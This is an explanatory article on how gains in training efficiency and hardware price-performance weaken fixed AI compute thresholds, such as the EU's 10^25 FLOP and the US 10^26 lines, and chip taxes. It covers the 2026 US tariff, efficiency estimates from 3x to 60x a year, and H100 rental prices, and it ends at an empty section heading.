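# How efficiency gains weaken fixed AI compute thresholds and chip taxes

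## What are compute thresholds and chip taxes meant to do?

Compute thresholds and chip taxes are ways to govern advanced AI through the computing power it uses. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer who uses more than that number to train a model takes on legal duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A chip tax is an excise on AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do most AI computation, and a government collects it when someone makes, imports or sells the chip. The European Union adopted a compute threshold in 2024, and several US states also have them. The United States has charged a narrow import duty on AI chips since January 2026.

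Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Computing power is easier to base a rule on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) gives the usual reasons: every model needs it, more of it tends to improve performance, a developer can estimate it before training, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The paper recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers further review, since training compute does not track every risk.

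### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Compute thresholds apply to the total, so a slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can cross the same threshold as a fast one that runs for a month.

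For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

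6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s. If each chip sustained 40% of that, 16,000 of them would perform about 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the training run in 69 days.

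The formula covers only the main training run. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for what else to count. Most published estimates leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the formula gives only a minimum for the total under the Act.

None of these counts includes inference, the computing a model needs each time it answers a user, although for a popular system it can add up to far more than training did. Buyers, however, pay a chip tax whether they will use the chips to train models or to run them.

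### What an operation buys, and what a dollar buys

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better architectures, data and training methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If methods become three times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 10^25 operations achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations then, but its legal compute count is still 10^25.

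Hardware price-performance is measured as computing speed per dollar of equipment or as operations per dollar of rented time. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At the sustained speed above, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour, or 7.2 × 10^17 per dollar, so a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. At half the rent, the same run costs about $69 million. Both algorithmic efficiency and price-performance have been rising for years.

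### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as a model with "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model does not present such risks despite exceeding the threshold,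 and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The recital that explains the article's reasoning calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

The first draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. The version that passed the legislature also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. At the rental prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations is right at the operations threshold and comfortably above the cost threshold. At half the rent, it would fall below the cost threshold and the law would not cover the model, even though the model itself was the same. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost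 more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, still uses the 10^26 figure to define a frontier model. It drops the $100 million test and instead places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26, and Illinois' SB 315 is a similar state law.

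### Three ways to tax a chip

Take a chip that costs $30,000 and runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 trillion operations per second. (The price and the tax rates are only for illustration.)

- A percentage tax of 25%: 0.25 × $30,000 = $7,500.
- A per-chip tax of $7,500: 1 chip × $7,500 = $7,500.
- A performance-based tax of $7.50 per trillion FLOP/s: 1,000 × $7.50 = $7,500.

At these rates, the buyer owes the same amount under all three taxes, but only while chip prices and speeds stay the same. The percentage tax depends on the price of the chips, the per-chip tax on their number, and the performance-based tax on their speed.

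Which form of chip tax makes sense depends on its purpose, and public debate often conflates two purposes. One is to raise revenue, mostly to replace taxes on wages if AI displaces workers. The other is to slow AI development. The two conflict because the tax collects less revenue when it deters purchases. Suppose buyers would take a million chips a year without a tax, and the tax is $7,500 per chip. If they keep buying as many, the tax raises $7.5 billion but doesn't slow AI development. If it deters 40% of purchases, buyers take 400,000 fewer chips and revenue falls to $4.5 billion.

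Most economists who object to these taxes treat them as a way to raise revenue. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht appeals to the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem, a standard result in public finance, under which governments should keep production as efficient as possible and then redistribute from the output. Computing power is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, so taxing it makes them all more expensive before there is any income to redistribute. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that such costs compound as goods pass from firm to firm, so the hidden tax on a final product depends on how many stages of production it went through. This is a good argument against a chip tax meant to raise money, but a much weaker one against a tax meant to make computing scarcer, because that tax works by raising input costs.

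Some people who want to slow AI also have doubts about blunt taxes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that token taxes and data center moratoriums are unattractive on their own. It proposes limiting the computing power that AI companies use for internal research, with a hard cap on the total and a progressive tax below the cap. A limit on individual training runs would serve as a backstop. Taxing one use of chips requires someone to know what each company is using its chips for.

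### The American debate of 2026

"Compute tax" became a common phrase in US politics during 2026, and it refers to several different taxes. *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes one version in which data center operators pay and another in which businesses and consumers pay for each token they use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centers and only two on chips: a computer equipment tax, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

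The bills in Congress have a similar balance. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes most of the main ones:

- Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers above 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt around the clock uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax comes to about $88 a year on a machine that may have cost $30,000.
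- Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens, at a rate that depends on the unemployment rate. The money would pay for job programs.
- Senator Ron Wyden would end several tax breaks for new data centers and add a tax on their operators' gross receipts.
- Senator Mark Warner would stop companies from deducting the full cost of AI data center equipment in the year they buy it.
- Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund. A separate report of his, according to the Tax Foundation, also calls for excise taxes on automating technology.

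None of these is called a chip tax, but Warner's bill comes closest to being one because it covers "any property used in an AI data center", including chips. Without the immediate deduction, a company would write computers off over about five years. At the 21% corporate tax rate and a 7% discount rate, that delay costs the buyer roughly 2.3% of the purchase price, so the bill would act like a small tax on the purchase. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, mostly by collecting revenue sooner. They object more strongly to Wyden's gross receipts tax. A 4% tax on sales takes 40% of the profit of a firm with a 10% margin, and twice the profit of a firm with a 2% margin.

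The supporters want different things. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wants the proceeds to go directly to ordinary people. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) are concerned with the erosion of the tax base, and conclude that consumption taxes may have to raise most of the revenue if AI displaces labor. They are unenthusiastic about taxing the equipment, and Albrecht quotes them comparing a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

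*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues against taxing compute for either purpose. It says that labor's share of income has fallen far too slowly to threaten the tax base, and that a tax meant to slow AI would send the investment to other countries. The second argument is the more serious one for a chip tax in a single country, since companies can build data centers where chips are cheaper. The first relies on seventy years of history, but the tax's supporters worry precisely that AI will break with that history.

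The one measure that already taxes AI chips is Proclamation 11002, which President Trump signed on January 14, 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets a duty of 25% of value on certain advanced chips on national security grounds. The stated purpose is to encourage manufacturing in the United States, not to raise revenue or slow AI. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are among the chips covered, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026). A chip's performance and memory bandwidth determine whether the duty applies, and its price determines how much the importer owes, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026).

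Very few importers owe the 25% duty, because it exempts chips for use in US data centers. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counts $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of 2026 on which importers paid no meaningful duty. At the full rate, they would have owed about $36 billion. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the duty in practice falls on chips bound for China.

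A broader tariff would be a true chip tax. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that one is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Citing Politico, Avcioglu (2026) reported in *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs* that in August 2026 officials were also considering duties on data center servers but had not settled on a rate. The computer industry is fighting this. CCIA, a trade association, calculates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data center, which implies that such equipment makes up about 62% of the cost.

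The industry has had some success. In November 2026 the administration proposed tariffs on more than a dozen economies but exempted chips and servers, except for an extra duty of up to 10% on technology from China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. The same month, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" that would penalise American companies for building abroad, but he gave no details, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

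### A fixed number for a moving target

The thresholds and taxes share a weakness, which is that each uses a fixed figure (10^25 operations, $100 million, 25% of the price) as a proxy for what AI systems can do, which no statute can measure directly. The rate of Casar's token tax varies, but with unemployment rather than with AI capabilities.

The capability that corresponds to a given compute figure changes as methods and hardware improve. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, so the European presumption applies. If better methods halve the requirement, the next developer can reach the same abilities with 0.75 × 10^25 operations, and the presumption does not apply. The effect of a tax changes in a similar way. If a new chip does twice the work at the same $30,000 price, the 25% duty still raises $7,500, but the buyer pays half as much tax per operation.

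## How fast are training methods and hardware improving?

By various estimates, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 1.6× to 60× a year. Hardware appeared to improve much more steadily, at about 1.3× a year, until rents for AI chips jumped in 2026.

A rate of 3× a year means that a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. The same rate can be written as a halving time:

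halving time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly rate)

The compute requirement halves every 7.6 months at 3× a year, every 4.6 months at 6×, and about every 2 months at 60×.

### From 3× to 60× a year

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study, measured how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11× gain over the same seven years.

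For language models, the usual figure of about 3× a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their yardstick was loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on standard collections of English text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

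loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The equation accounts for progress by increasing N and D by a fixed percentage with each year of publication, as if later researchers had bigger models and more text than they really did. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth in N and D together gives the growth in effective compute. In the best fit, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to effective compute growing 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×).

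The estimate is less certain than its wide use suggests. The trend implies savings of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a later recalculation on updated data, which kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI.) The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only up to 2023, so it is best treated as a historical rate.

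Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. A single benchmark is no good for measuring progress over many years, because models soon score close to 100% on it. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

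They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Meta used the same training recipe for every model size within several Llama families, so differences within a family show the effect of compute alone. Across three families, k averaged 0.168. With k at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×, a year.

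This calculation is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from just twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family to estimate k gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their central figure rises to 9× when they follow the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest capability.

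The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper takes a capability level, such as 30 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of ten benchmarks), and lists the models that reach it in order of release. It keeps each model that used less training compute than all the earlier ones on the list, then fits a line through those models. The slope is the yearly fall in training compute at that level. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median slope across levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels the author considered more reliable was 57× a year, which is rounded to 60× in the title.

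The slopes for individual levels vary widely: about 9× a year at 20 points, 210× at 25, 17× at 30 and 30,000× at 45. The 30,000× figure is an artefact of when two models were released. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, although training did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

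Critics raised this in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author reran the numbers without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very compute-intensive model. The weighted average came out at 44× and the median was still 16×, so the median looks more robust. One critic who called the method unreliable still expected a fall of about 13× on the same measure over the following year.

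A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. The author's overall estimate is more cautious than the title suggests, at 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

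### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap comes from how progress is measured. Developers can train models on the kinds of question found in benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Both raise scores without a matching gain in general ability, so estimates based on benchmarks are likely to show faster progress than those based on loss. Erdil and Besiroglu also showed, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), that Hernandez and Brown's method could give rates about ten times apart, depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so the improvement in methods looks small.

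The estimates also cover different stages of training. After pre-training, developers train a model further. This post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training. Benchmark scores include its benefits, but the compute figures behind them mostly cover only pre-training. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Developers get this gain only once, when they switch from ordinary models to reasoning models.

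Reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to use. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model was cheaper to train but more expensive to run on the tests because it wrote many more tokens for each answer. Counting these extra tokens makes a large difference to estimates of how fast prices are falling. MIRI found that the price per token at a given capability level fell by a median of 37× a year, while other researchers, who counted all the tokens a model needs to complete a benchmark, found a fall of only 5× to 10×.

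After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, those researchers estimated an improvement of about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate and a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three numbers are similar, but there is no particular reason why they should agree, because one describes pre-training loss, another describes the price of answers, and Amodei's is an insider's impression.

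Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further better methods take the leading developers than older methods would have with the same compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because observing it directly would require training a 2012-style model with a modern amount of compute. Catch-up progress is usually faster, because followers know that the target is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can use the leading model's output as training data. It is also the rate that matters most for a fixed compute threshold.

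#### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

When a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one (distillation), the measured efficiency gain depends on whether the larger model's training compute is counted. Suppose one developer uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, and another uses 10^24 to distil it into a smaller one that does nearly as well. The gain is 100× if only the smaller model's compute is counted, but there is no gain if both are. If ten developers each distil the same large model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, or 1.1 × 10^25 per small model, which is a gain of about 9×.

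Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from the 6× estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. MIRI included them, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to build new ones. MIRI has the better argument for catch-up progress, because a follower who can distil a model doesn't have to pay to train the original. That argument would fail if leading companies kept competitors from using their models' output. It also has little bearing on progress at the frontier, since distillation helps a smaller model approach its teacher but does not by itself produce a more capable one. Nobody outside the companies can apply either rule cleanly, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

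#### Better data or better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" may be a poor name for much of what these studies measure. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it comes from better training data, although he sees signs that new architectures and training methods have begun to contribute more. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now select text carefully and generate a lot of it with other models.

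Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better training recipes on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the European threshold. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

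Multiplying those gains would give 44× over six years, but the measured improvement from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair was only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. This is the lowest of the recent estimates, probably because the experiment left out post-training and synthetic data, and because some of the innovations it tested were designed to keep much larger runs stable.

There are also statistical problems. The 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly untrue. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. After reviewing this evidence, the Epoch AI post gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and says the guess could change from one day to the next.

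### Gains that grow with scale

A yearly rate makes sense only if an improvement saves about the same share of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources of the 22,000× gain and found that this assumption fails for the most important improvement of the period.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The researchers also compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the kind of network favoured before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying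 their separate gains would give 21.7.

Published estimates for changes the study didn't test contributed further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain from tested and untested changes was about 76×, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

Their answer is that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Loss has a floor that no model can get below. Above that floor, it falls with compute C roughly as C^(−p), and the larger p is, the more a developer gains from extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger p for the Transformer than for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute saved gives:

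Transformer's advantage = constant × C^(1 − p(LSTM) ÷ p(Transformer))

Because the two values of p differ, the exponent is not zero, and the advantage of early Transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. It was 7.9× at an easy loss target, 29× at a harder one, and an estimated 77× or so at the compute budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a 2023 budget, gives an advantage of 352×.

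Researchers also changed how they divide a compute budget between model size and training data, which had a similar effect. An influential 2020 rule favoured large models trained on relatively little text, but in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that model size and data should grow together. The old rule wasted more compute on larger runs, and correcting it improved efficiency 3.7× at 2023 budgets. Including another 2.6× from improvements that work equally well at any scale, Gundlach and colleagues can account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360×.

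That is about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. They compare it with 2.8× a year for the earlier estimate, which somewhat understates the difference. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023, so it works out to about 3× a year.

The yearly rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget and never changes the design, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. The growing advantage over the LSTM comes entirely from the larger budget. The paper cites growth of 4.1× a year in the compute budgets of notable models, which implies that the advantage rises roughly with the 0.35 power of compute. If budgets grew by 2× a year instead, the advantage would rise by about 27% a year.

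There may be no single rate of progress for every developer. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a total factor of only about 20, which is less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

These results call for caution because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the exact totals are sensitive to the value of p for LSTMs, and few people have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale. Epoch AI also says that models recently kept improving while training compute grew little. Scale cannot explain that improvement, and better data is a more natural explanation.

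The results also do not contradict MIRI's much higher figure. Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at architecture up to 2023, while the followers in MIRI's analysis also had distillation, reasoning and newer data, and most of them trained at far larger scales. Those factors could help followers catch up quickly even if the architecture barely changed.

### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

The usual estimate is that hardware price-performance improves by about 1.3× a year, an Epoch AI figure quoted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, the price of an operation halves about every 32 months. After five years, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as many operations, while training methods improving at 3× a year would cut the number of operations needed for the same result by a factor of 243.

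The $30,000 chip from the tax example runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At the trend rate, a dollar would buy 43 billion FLOP/s a year later. Nvidia could achieve that by cutting the price to about $23,000 or by selling a chip 1.3 times as fast for $30,000. In practice, the gains come largely from new chips. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), H100 cards still sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, nearly four years after the chip's release.

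Speed per chip rises faster than speed per dollar because faster chips cost more. *H100 GPU cloud where to rent complete pricing guide for 2026*, published by a company that rents out the chips, reports that the H100 trains models about three times as fast as the A100, which came out roughly two years earlier. That is a gain in speed per chip of about 1.7× a year. If price-performance improved by 1.3× a year over those two years, an H100 would cost about 1.8 times as much as an A100.

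Some of the speed comes from storing numbers in fewer bits. A chip can use 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer per number, losing precision at each step down. Smaller numbers take up less memory, and the same area of silicon can process more of them per second. According to the rental company's guide, the H100 nearly doubles its throughput on language models by switching between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy claim deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor, but a doubling in speed is equivalent to more than two and a half years of the 1.3× trend.

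Differences in number format make chips harder to compare. If one chip's advertised speed is for 16-bit numbers and its successor's is for 8-bit numbers, up to half of the new speed may come from the format. Only developers who can train with the less precise 8-bit numbers get that part of the gain in operations per dollar. This source of improvement will eventually run out, because the number of bits can only be cut so far. The training compute formula gives the same total in every format.

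### What the shortage of 2026 did to prices

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 they got more expensive. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and by then providers had no chips left to rent out on demand. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported an H100 rent of $3.28 an hour on the computing exchange Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were apparently renting older ones instead.

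Estimates of the H100 rental price vary by source. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour from an index of transactions and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. The last column below assumes, as earlier, that an H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed.

| Date | Measure | H100 per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
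| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| September 2026 | Ornn exchange (정) | $3.28 | $228 million |
| October 2026 | Transactions (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| October 2026 | Advertised rates (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million |

These series aren't strictly comparable, but all the 2026 prices are well above the October 2025 price. If the $1.70 contract price and the $2.74 transaction price are comparable enough, a dollar bought about 38% fewer operations after a year, whereas it would have bought 30% more under the 1.3× trend.

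From January to October, rents rose more for newer chips (120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200) than for the H100 (35%), according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At September's rents, a B200 cost just over twice as much per hour as an H100, so it had to do more than twice the work to be cheaper per unit of work. The H200 rented for 39% more than the H100, although both have the same peak arithmetic speed. The H200 has more and faster memory, which a count of operations per dollar doesn't measure.

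There is little sign of a return to the old trend. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 17% to 21% on October 1, taking the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), updated in November, put most on-demand rates between $2 and $7. The only hint of lower prices is from early December, when *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* showed 24 of 82 listings at least 20% below their 90-day median. This is weak evidence because the site earns commission on rentals and mixes data center chips with gaming cards.

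The shortage therefore reversed the trend for renters. Its effect on buyers is harder to determine because July's purchase prices alone don't show a trend. A shortage can raise rents for a year or two without changing how fast engineers improve the chips, so 1.3× is still a reasonable assumption over five years or more, though it can be badly wrong over a single year.

Even so, matching an old model probably became cheaper. If methods improved by 3× while a dollar bought 38% fewer operations, the cost of reaching a fixed capability fell by a factor of almost 1.9.

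### Three cases for later calculations

The longest record supports the low case of 3× a year. Progress could be slower, as in the experiments that found 2.1× and 1.57×, but those experiments left out most of what happens after pre-training. A follower who can distil a stronger model probably improves faster than 3× a year.

The middle case is 6×, which includes some of the gains from post-training and is lower than Epoch AI's guess of 10×. The 6× figure is based on a dozen Llama models, so it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

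The high case, 60× a year, describes followers under favourable conditions and is only safe to use for about a year at a time. Compounded over three years, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 216,000. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. After three years at 60×, a single H100 could train an equally capable model in about twelve hours, using fewer than 2 × 10^19 operations. That is close to the budget of the small models that Patel and Han tested on easy multiple-choice questions.

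The cost columns multiply each rate by 1.3 for hardware. They describe a long-run average, and for 2026 they are too optimistic.

| Case | Compute needed falls by | Halving time | Cost falls by | Halving time | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3× a year | 7.6 months | 3.9× a year | 6.1 months | Fair for pre-training up to 2023; probably slow for followers now |
| Middle | 6× a year | 4.6 months | 7.8× a year | 4.0 months | A reasonable central guess with a very wide margin |
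| High | 60× a year | 2.0 months | 78× a year | 1.9 months | Possible for followers over a year; not credible over several |

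## What happens to a fixed threshold as efficiency improves?

Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so some models that legislators wanted to cover fall below a fixed compute threshold. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more developers cross the threshold with models far behind the best. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that hardware and software progress would erode many forms of compute governance, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still lists efficiency gains among the main threats to it.

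### Why the threshold drifts both ways

Let T be the threshold in operations and H the number of operations a dollar buys. Let A be algorithmic efficiency relative to the year the law takes effect, so that A starts at 1. Capability depends on effective compute, which is A times training compute. Three quantities follow:

effective compute of a model just below the threshold = A × T

compute that now gives the capability T originally stood for = T ÷ A

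cost of reaching the threshold = T ÷ H

When algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles, a model just below the threshold (T) is as capable as a model trained with 2T operations used to be. Any model with training compute between T ÷ A and T has at least the capability legislators had in mind, but the law doesn't cover it. When hardware efficiency (H) doubles, crossing the threshold costs half as much, but a model trained with T operations is no more capable than before. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) criticises the EU AI Act for overlooking this difference. The Act names both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend the threshold, although hardware efficiency only affects how many developers can afford to cross it.

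More developers cross a fixed threshold mainly because spending on hardware is rising, and cheaper hardware contributes less. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training run at 4.6× a year. Spending on its hardware grows by about 3× a year, price-performance by 1.3× and the length of the run by about 1.13×, which together give roughly 4.4×.

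Whether a fixed T becomes too high or too low depends on what the law is for. Suppose legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Unless defences improve, that ability is as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, and a fixed T becomes too high. The EU AI Act, however, is aimed at capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target. On that reading, a fixed T becomes too low.

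### Three years at 10^25

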